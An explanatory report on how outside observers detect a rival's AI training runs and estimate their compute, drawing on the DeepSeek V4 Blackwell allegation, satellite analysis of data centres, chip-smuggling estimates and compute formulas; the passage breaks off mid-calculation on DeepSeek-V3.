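# Detecting a rival's AI training runs and judging what the resulting models can do

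## What can be known about a rival's training runs and models

States that compete in artificial intelligence want to know whether a foreign company or government has gathered a large number of AI chips, whether it has trained a model on them, and how much computation that took. They also want to know what the finished model can do and whether to worry about it. Data centres and chip shipments leave traces that satellites or customs offices can detect, but a finished model is a computer file whose abilities appear only when somebody runs it. This difference matters to intelligence agencies and to anyone drafting a treaty on AI, because the parties will hesitate to accept limits they cannot check.

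### The DeepSeek claim of February 2026

According to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters on 23 February 2026 that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwells. These are the US company's most advanced AI chips, and US export controls bar them from China. In The Telegraph India's report, the official also said that the chips were "likely" at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the model "likely" relied on distillation (training one model on the outputs or judgements of another) from the models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips.

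The official stated the chip as fact, but the place and the method only as probable. The official would not say how the US government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The story doesn't give the number of chips, the amount of computation, or what the model could do. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had already put the number at several thousand Blackwells. According to The Standard's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026), some reports alleged that smugglers had dismantled the chips in third countries and carried them into China; Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of this and that "such smuggling seems farfetched".

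The official did not name the model. Reuters expected its release as soon as the following week, but it took two months. DeepSeek (2026) lists no release between V3.2, on 1 December 2025, and the preview of V4, on 24 April 2026, so the model was almost certainly V4. It came in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and anyone could download both.

When DeepSeek launched V4, it did not disclose which processors it had trained the model on, according to The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology* (2026). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* reported that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei said its own chips were used for some of the training. Huawei's claim doesn't contradict the official, since a company can use different chips for different stages of training.

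Technical evidence came only in November 2026, when Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training begins, a program fills the model with random-looking numbers. Their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and training leaves a few of these numbers almost unchanged. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of starting settings and chip layouts for ones that reproduce the nearly unchanged numbers. V4-Flash matched a chip with 148 cores and V4-Pro one with 152, both of which are Blackwell core counts. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. However, Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) points out that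 no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips and that the public code lacked data for V4-Pro.

The match is good support for the official's statement about the chip, but it only reveals which chip produced the starting numbers, and DeepSeek could have moved the job to other hardware afterwards. It also doesn't show where the chips were. *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) explains that some Chinese firms remotely use data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and Nvidia may legally export Blackwells there. There is a little public evidence for Inner Mongolia in DoNews' *DeepSeekV4*, a Chinese news page. An item dated 15 April 2026 reports that DeepSeek was recruiting data centre staff for the first time, for its own computing infrastructure at Ulanqab, in that region. The item mentions Chinese-made chips but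 no Blackwells. It makes a DeepSeek site in the region plausible, but it is weak evidence that a Blackwell cluster was already running there in February.

Outsiders could not measure the model's capabilities until they had the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4-Pro after its release and judged it about eight months behind the leading American models, a larger gap than DeepSeek's own scores suggest.

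### Training, weights and inference

A language model is a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called *weights*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). A *training run* is one continuous job in which many chips adjust the weights together. At each step, the model predicts each token in a batch of text from the tokens before it. The software then measures the error, works out which way to move each weight to reduce it, and shifts the weights slightly in those directions. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so training took at least about 350,000 steps.

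Each chip handles only a share of the work, so the chips must constantly exchange results, and developers therefore favour large groups of chips with fast connections. Unemployment Labs assumes that V4-Pro's run lasted two to three months. The usual measure of a run's size is its *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A common approximation is six operations per active weight per token:

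6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

for V4-Pro. An outsider can do this sum only because DeepSeek published both inputs.

All of that describes *pretraining*, the first and most general stage, which produces a model that continues text well but isn't yet much of an assistant. *Post-training* then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and work with software tools. Each specialist learned first from good examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever earned a high score. DeepSeek then distilled the specialists into a single model. The teachers in this published account are DeepSeek's own models, so the account neither confirms nor refutes the official's allegation about American ones.

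*Inference* means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its weights. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. Inference and training can be hard to tell apart in a data centre, because the same chips can do both and a popular service answers enough questions to keep a large cluster busy. Reinforcement learning combines the two, because the model has to generate many answers, which software then scores and uses to adjust the weights.

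How good a model looks also depends on how long it reasons before it answers. V4 has three settings for this, and on reasoning tests the small V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro when it has a larger reasoning budget.

Model weights are portable, which is the important fact about them for an observer. DeepSeek stores most of V4-Pro's weights at four bits each, so the whole model is a file of around a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive. Anyone with the file, suitable software and enough chips can run the model, even after the data centre that produced it has closed or gone back to other work.

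### From a building to a capability

An observer who starts from outside and wants to end with a judgement about danger has to establish a series of claims:

1. A data centre exists at a certain place.
2. It holds a certain number of AI chips of a certain type.
3. The chips are training a model.
4. The run used a certain amount of computation.
5. The finished model reaches certain scores on tests.
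6. Its owner can do certain things with it, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks.

Without a rival's help, a state can learn most about the data centre itself. It can use what arms control specialists call *national technical means*, which include satellites, signal interception and other monitoring from outside the rival's territory. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) define the term as methods that a state can use without the other's approval, so they also count whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. They note that commercial satellites already show details smaller than a metre, enough to identify specialised cooling units, and that infrared cameras can detect the heat from thousands of chips. A determined state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water to make detection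 harder.

But a hot building with a heavy power supply may hold ordinary servers or older AI chips. The power supply limits how many chips the building can run but doesn't show how many are there. Customs records and large payments help narrow the estimate, though less so where a country makes its own chips or buyers use shell companies. Such estimates can be far off, as with the Blackwells, which on paper China should not have had.

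Knowing what chips a rival has doesn't establish what they are being used for. They may be answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations, and some may be idle. Wasil and colleagues think that even inspectors inside the building would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run. Other proposals also depend on the host's cooperation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, lists monitors on a chip's memory traffic, tamper-proof enclosures and taps on the cluster's network. Without such cooperation, the best evidence that a run is under way is likely to come from someone who works on it, either directly or through an intercepted message.

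The amount of computation in a training run follows from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the run used. Outsiders seldom know the last two. Unemployment Labs used V4-Pro's size and token count to estimate the number of chips, and its range was still 750 to 6,000, with a best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500. An observer who counts chips to estimate the amount of computation faces the same unknowns.

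Knowing exactly how much computation a training run used would not be enough to predict the model's test scores. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the pretrained V4-Flash beats DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 on most of the paper's benchmarks, although it uses about a third as many weights per token. DeepSeek credits the gain to better design, data and training methods, none of which satellites can observe. To get scores, an observer needs the weights, or at least permission to query the model, or else has to trust the developer's own figures.

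Test scores only sample a model's abilities, because each test covers particular tasks under particular conditions, with a given set of tools and a given budget for each answer. What the owner can achieve with the model also depends on how skilfully its staff draw out those abilities, how many copies it can run, and what other resources it has. A model that gives excellent advice on chemistry, for example, is more useful to an owner with a laboratory.

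At every one of these steps the lower claim is compatible with several versions of the next, so proof of one only makes the next more or less likely. The losses also compound. Suppose that an observer is certain of the site and 80% confident in each of the five inferences after it, given that the ones before it hold. The confidence that the whole account is right is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% for each step it is still only 59%. (The percentages are an illustration. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

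Observers don't have to start at the first step, however. The official's February 2026 claim started at the third, with a finished training run on a known type of chip, and treated the site as only probable. The weight analysis identified a chip without locating any building. CAISI got its scores by downloading the model, which didn't require knowing where it was trained. Evidence that enters at a later step avoids the losses at earlier ones, but it usually depends on something a rival controls, such as an employee's loyalty or a decision to publish.

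### Did it happen, how large was it, and how dangerous is the result?

An observer can answer one of these questions well and know almost nothing about the others. The V4 training run certainly happened, because the model is public. Its size is known approximately, and its chips are known with fair confidence. Assessments of how dangerous the model is depend on tests that began only after anyone in the world could download it.

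Much less can be known about a model that its owner keeps secret. An observer may catch signs of a training run during the weeks or months when the chips are busy, but once the run ends the building looks as it did before. A developer could also split the work among several smaller sites, which Wasil and colleagues list as one of the weaknesses of monitoring from outside. The run's size can be estimated from chips and electricity, but only within wide margins. An upper bound may be enough, because it rules out any run too large for the site to have completed in the time available.

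There is no comparable bound on how dangerous a model can be. A small run can produce a model that is strong in one narrow, harmful field, and a huge run can produce one that is less capable than expected. A pretrained model can also become more capable after the run ends, through further post-training, better tools or more computation per answer, none of which requires a new large run that a satellite could find.

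## Finding data centres and counting AI chips

An outside observer can estimate how many AI chips a rival has in two ways. One is to find the data centres and work out how many chips each could power and cool. The other is to trace chips from the factory to the companies that buy, rent or smuggle them. Both methods leave a wide margin of error, but their errors have different causes, so each is a useful check on the other.

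### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes a map of large AI data centres with estimates of their power supply and chips. Its *Methodology* is the fullest public account of how this is done.

The analysts usually get a rough location from a company announcement, a news story or a database, and then search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they looked for freshly cleared land there, found several large buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

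From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse, and analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, placed around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, which usually run on diesel, are rectangular boxes in neat rows along the walls. Power arrives from the grid at a substation. In the United States this is usually an open grey lot full of cables and metal boxes, but in China it is often inside its own building. Free, low-resolution images show when builders cleared the land and put on the roof, but to count fans, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

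Fans help analysts estimate a data centre's power use because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch's analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They convert these measurements into megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity with formulas they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit for the site gives almost exactly the same figure.

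Some of the heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so the analysts divide by an overhead factor to get the *IT power*, which is the electricity available to the computers:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

They then divide by the power that each chip needs:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)

The second overhead covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment around the AI chips. Epoch's general multiplier for it is 1.74. With that multiplier, a site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 82,000 chips that draw 700 watts each, as Nvidia's H100 does.

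The power per chip is the weak point of the estimate, because satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Where the owner hasn't disclosed them, Epoch looks at which chips the company was acquiring about three months before the building opened. To compare sites with different hardware, it then converts the result to *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same processing speed.

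Epoch's published error figures are for power, so they don't include errors in identifying the type of chip. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, attributes this range to fan speed, which analysts can't determine by counting fans. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, and in other cases they were between 77% and 118% of a reference value from another source. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That may be a little optimistic, since the analysts had tuned the model on the same reference data.

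Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a larger error. When Epoch's analysts applied their cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They might not have noticed the mistake if the estimate had been more plausible.

Permits and company statements help to catch such errors. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Few sites outside the United States have that much documentation.

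### A Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia

The method can still produce a detailed history of a Chinese site once somebody has located it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus near Hohhot from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land after an official ceremony. The analysts used small signs to judge when each building started operating. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. These smears appeared on Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025. In March 2026 the analysts saw water vapour above some of those towers but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4 had the smears too, and cars were parked outside. Building 5 followed in August, which brought the estimate for the campus to 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e.

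According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, this corresponds to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Epoch estimated that the campus's four densely cooled buildings, one of them not yet in use, have a capacity of 286 MW. It compared this with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are close enough that a large error in the power estimate is unlikely.

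The number of chips is less certain. Epoch scaled the buildings' capacity down to about 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the surrounding district, and inferred the chip types from Huawei's sales. The chip type alone could change the result more than the usual error in estimating cooling. Xataka cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as their Chinese counterparts. If the same three buildings held those chips, 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e. Huawei is unlikely to fill its own campus with Nvidia chips, but an analyst couldn't rule that out for a less familiar owner.

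### Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images can also help check what companies say about their sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, one under construction in the United Arab Emirates and one operating in the United States. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch's map.

In October 2024 Khazna, a Gulf data centre company, announced a 100 MW data centre in Ajman and correctly said that work had begun. A free image from the day before, with pixels ten metres wide, shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows bare earth where part of the foundations should have been. Images from late May and June show builders still working on the foundation layers, and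 the metal frame was not nearly complete until around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study.

Khazna also pushed back the opening date. It had first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it expected to complete the "initial project phase" in December 2026. The images fit the later date much better. This is reassuring for an intelligence agency, because a rival that exaggerates its progress on a building site will have trouble hiding the truth from anyone who can buy satellite images.

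The American site is Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. Three substations are visible there. The local utility had published the planned capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The analyst inferred that the third could also supply about 150 MW because it was about as large as the bigger of those two. The utility confirmed this when it announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW and would get another 150 MW through a new substation. Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, which includes the utility's total of 300 MW but is too wide to be much help on its own.

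The most consequential finding in Memphis came from a flight commissioned to photograph xAI's site. It found 35 gas turbines, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. The Federation of American Scientists calls this a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and it later received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The limit on turbines was easy to check because they stand outdoors, but a limit on chips would be much harder to check in this way.

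### How far the images can be trusted

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread, according to a study by the Federation of American Scientists. They thought it difficult to tell the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from an image. The Federation responds that images can't show indoor hardware, but that they provide an independent check on construction and a rough estimate of capacity.

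In practice the two positions are close. Heim and Pilz were right to be pessimistic about identifying the type of chip, which Epoch mostly takes from sales data. They were probably too pessimistic about estimating power, at least for large modern sites with visible cooling. But even at those sites, the cooling towers don't show how many racks are filled, because a half-empty hall has the same towers as a full one.

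Finding the site is a more serious problem for anyone watching a rival. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centres without knowing their locations in advance, because the buildings can be too generic. The owners of both sites it studied had announced them. The images of Ajman show construction yards in May 2024, five months before Khazna's announcement, but the analyst already knew the location.

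### What satellites miss

Epoch estimated that on 6 November 2026 its map covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. According to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, the figure a year earlier was about 15%. Perhaps half of the world's AI chips are still missing from one of the best public trackers.

Small sites probably account for much of this. Epoch acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power. Such a site may occupy part of an office block or an old factory and lack the rows of cooling units that distinguish a large campus. Some large data centres are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power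 in the same space, but a state that wanted to hide a site might accept the extra cost.

Thermal cameras might help show which buildings are running. The satellite company SatVu launched one with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests analysts could use it to study the heat from data halls, chillers and substations.

Images also don't show who uses a building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power, but says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Better information on users tends to come from people, who can reveal plans that an analyst couldn't learn by measuring a building. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by TechNode (2026), said that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a site it is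 building in the same region and intends to use them for inference.

Most American analysts would like to map China's data centres, but public coverage of them is thin. Epoch's database consists mostly of American sites, and the permits that help analysts study those sites are often unavailable in other countries. Strider (2025), a company that sells business intelligence, said it had identified 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, of which 106 were operating. The count is hard to verify and Strider has an interest in impressive numbers, but checking even half as many sites would be a lot of work for a small team. Governments have better satellites and more analysts, so they presumably cover China better than the public does, but how much better is secret.

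### Following the chips

The alternative is to start with the supply of chips. A country's stock of AI chips is the number it has made or legally imported, plus those smuggled in, minus those that have broken or been retired. Its companies can also rent chips abroad, as some Chinese firms do in Malaysia.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers keep records. Before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with export rules, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Domestic production is harder to measure, but analysts can look for bottlenecks. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type that few companies can make, so the memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in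 ten times as much usable memory as China produced, its output in 2028 would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Such an upper bound is useful because it holds no matter how well the chip factories hide their output.

The number of smuggled chips is much more uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's. The several thousand Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly used would be a small part of the smuggled chips, if they were in China at all.

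Epoch made two estimates and combined them. For the *diversion* estimate, it added up public allegations, from indictments and investigative journalism, about chips that had left legitimate supply chains. The total was about 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up nearly 90% of it. In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. The prosecutors explicitly claim that $510 million of those servers arrived. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch quotes, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 went to China.

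Epoch therefore lowers the alleged total to account for inaccurate allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters far more. Suppose 130,000 H100e from the known cases really reached China. If investigators detect 25% of smuggling, Epoch's central assumption, the true total is 520,000. If they detect 10%, it is 1.3 million, and if they detect 80%, it is about 160,000. Epoch's main text uses this range of 10% to 80%, although one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. Its assumptions about the allegations' general accuracy range from 61% to 94%, which changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5.

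Nobody can measure the detection rate well, since that would require knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch drew on research into other offences, which suggests detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling may be easier to uncover than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. This is a reasonable argument for a higher rate, but it gives little idea of how much higher.

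C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, around half of one per cent of the amount in the Supermicro case. Either the largest schemes rarely appear in such records, or they are very hard to recognise there.

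The *resale* estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers have to advertise to find customers. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. The evidence comes from journalists. For instance, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, and a New York Times reporter heard of one order for 2,000 chips. Few dealers reveal their annual sales, so Epoch's range for a typical dealer runs from 204 to 12,000 chips a year.

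| Epoch's estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two estimates overlap a lot, which is encouraging, but the combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch got it by averaging random draws from the two estimates, which lets a high error in one cancel a low error in the other. That works well if the errors are independent, but the estimates share some cases, and both depend on what journalists and prosecutors managed to find.

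Other researchers have reached similar figures, but the three estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch modelled its resale estimate on that work, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used it as a starting point for his own total of 452,000 H100e.

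### How much computing power could China hide from a treaty?

Most of these smugglers wanted to sell chips to whoever would pay. A government preparing to cheat on an agreement would have more resources and stronger reasons for secrecy. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that includes a US–China deal to slow AI development. A supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal began.

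The estimate assumes that China begins to divert chips one year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States competently carries out the policies the scenario recommends. Success for China means that the United States has no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might still strongly suspect one. The authors say they disagreed about this part of the analysis while writing it and remain quite uncertain.

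A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Even the low end is more than twice the estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus.

The range also looks low beside Epoch's estimates of past smuggling. Epoch's median is about 3% of the world's computing power, and subtracting every chip in the publicly alleged cases leaves about 1.7%, which is still above the AI Futures range's upper limit of 1.4%. The two estimates are compatible, because Epoch's covers two years of fairly weak enforcement, while the scenario covers one year under much stricter rules. But the comparison suggests that the 1.4% limit would be too low if American enforcement stayed as it was in 2024 and 2025.

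### Comparing the two counts

If analysts know roughly how many chips a country has obtained, they can subtract those they have located to estimate how many remain unlocated. Epoch's coverage figure of 45% comes from a similar calculation for the whole world. Its interval runs from 30% to 78%, so the estimate is rough even when most of the chips are in countries with active journalists and public companies.

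Analysts who count chips by site tend to overestimate when they trust plans and buildings. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* relays an Al Jazeera investigation of a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show the campus replacing farmland and a village in about 15 months. Its developer says the finished campus will have room for a million AI processors. That is about twice as many as Huawei shipped in all of 2024, so chip supply may well determine how full the campus gets.

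Supply-based counts tend to be too low because they miss smuggling that leaves no record. Analysts can look for signs of this gap in data centre plans and buildings. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* relays Bloomberg's finding that the developers of projects mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai intended to use chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to them. A count based on export licences would have missed all of those chips, though counting all 115,000 from the plans could be too high because some may never have arrived.

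The two counts are not fully independent, because Epoch often infers the chips at a site from sales data. A mistake in that data can appear in both totals and make them agree, so a third figure is helpful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up imports, domestic production, smuggling and rented chips abroad, and got about 2.8 million H100e. In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino instead estimated how many chips China would need to run its AI services and train its models. He calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100e and then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips were in use at any moment, which also gave 2.8 million.

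The match is weak evidence, because Corvino considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips in use, and those values would give 5.6 million and 1.9 million. He accepts that both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Estimates can also differ because they count different things. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, projected that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, but an accelerator may be much slower than an H100.

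Electricity links the two counts most directly, because every smuggled chip must draw power somewhere. Epoch's median of 660,000 H100e would need about 800 MW of IT power if all the chips were H100s, using the same overhead as before. Newer chips would need less. A single campus of that size would be among the largest in China, and a satellite analyst would have a good chance of noticing it. If the same chips were spread over a hundred buildings, each building would need only 8 MW, far below the size at which Epoch's coverage becomes unreliable.

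## Estimating how much computation a run used

Suppose an observer has a rough chip count for a site and good reason to think a training run took place there. Two standard formulas estimate the run's compute. One multiplies the hardware's computing speed by the time it ran, and the other counts the arithmetic needed to train the model.

### The two formulas

The hardware formula is:

C = n × p × u × t

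C is the training compute in FLOP, n is the number of chips working on the run, and p is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. The letter u stands for *utilisation*, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the "advertised theoretical maximum". Peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, because shorter numbers are quicker to multiply. Nvidia's H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections. For this chip, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers.

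Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, utilisation in large training runs is typically 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists some runs outside that range, including OpenAI's GPT-3 at 25% and Google's LaMDA at 56.5%. Developers rarely publish their utilisation, and a later analysis by Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models.

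The second formula is the one that gave about 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek's V4-Pro:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model trains on it. To predict the next token, the chips do about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more. For models such as DeepSeek's, N counts only the active weights.

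An outsider can estimate the number of chips at a site and look up their peak speed, but usually only the developer knows the run's exact dates, its utilisation and how many of the chips it used. The second formula is even harder for an outsider to use. Anyone who has the weights can count them, but the file doesn't record the number of training tokens, D, which has to come from the developer, an informant or a guess.

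Epoch AI prefers the second formula when its inputs are available, because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. For the few models where its researchers could apply both, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7. For a secret model, though, an observer will normally have to use the hardware formula.

When almost nothing is known about the hardware or the data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from the model's test scores. It fits curves to models whose compute and scores are both public, then uses them to estimate how much compute would typically produce the new model's scores. This method requires access to the model, or at least trustworthy scores, and it overestimates the compute of a developer with unusually efficient methods. The estimate also can't serve as independent evidence of capability, because it is based on capability measurements. Epoch recommends leaving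 such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an observer estimates that a site holds 100,000 H100e, but could be wrong by a factor of two either way because of possible errors in the site's power and the type of chip. The developer used between half and all of the chips for 60 to 120 days, at a utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5.

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
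|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at the site (H100e) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 4 |
| Share of the chips on the run | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Utilisation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Duration (seconds) | 5.2 million | 10.4 million | 2 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 27 |

The bottom row is the product of the rows above it. The highest estimate is about 27 times the lowest. Their geometric mean is √(4 × 10²⁵ × 10²⁷), or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

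Either extreme requires the observer to be wrong about all four uncertain quantities in the same direction. If each had a 10% chance of being at or below its low value, and the errors were independent, all four would be that low only once in 10,000 cases. Usually the observer overestimates some quantities and underestimates others, so the errors partly cancel.

The standard way to allow for this is to convert the errors to logarithms, square them, add them up and take the square root. Measured from the middle of its own range, the chip count can be off by a factor of 2, the share and the duration by 1.41 each, and utilisation by 1.29:

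√((ln 2)² + (ln 1.41)² + (ln 1.41)² + (ln 1.29)²) ≈ √(0.48 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.07) ≈ 0.89

Converting back gives a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4, so the estimate is 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a range of roughly 8 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶.

The chip count contributes about 60% of the sum under the square root. If the observer knew it exactly, the factor would fall from 2.4 to 1.7. Knowing the exact utilisation instead would only lower it to 2.3, so an observer who can learn just one of these numbers gains most from the chip count.

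The narrower range is better for judging how large a run probably was. But an inspector who wants to rule out a run above a treaty limit needs the upper extreme of 10²⁷, because a government that meant to cheat could choose to use every chip for the full 120 days. The errors in the estimate would then not be independent. A run spread over several sites could exceed even 10²⁷, and Pilz and colleagues expect such runs to become more common as single sites run short of power.

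### Checking the formulas on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3, its December 2024 model, to test both formulas. It reported 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The second formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

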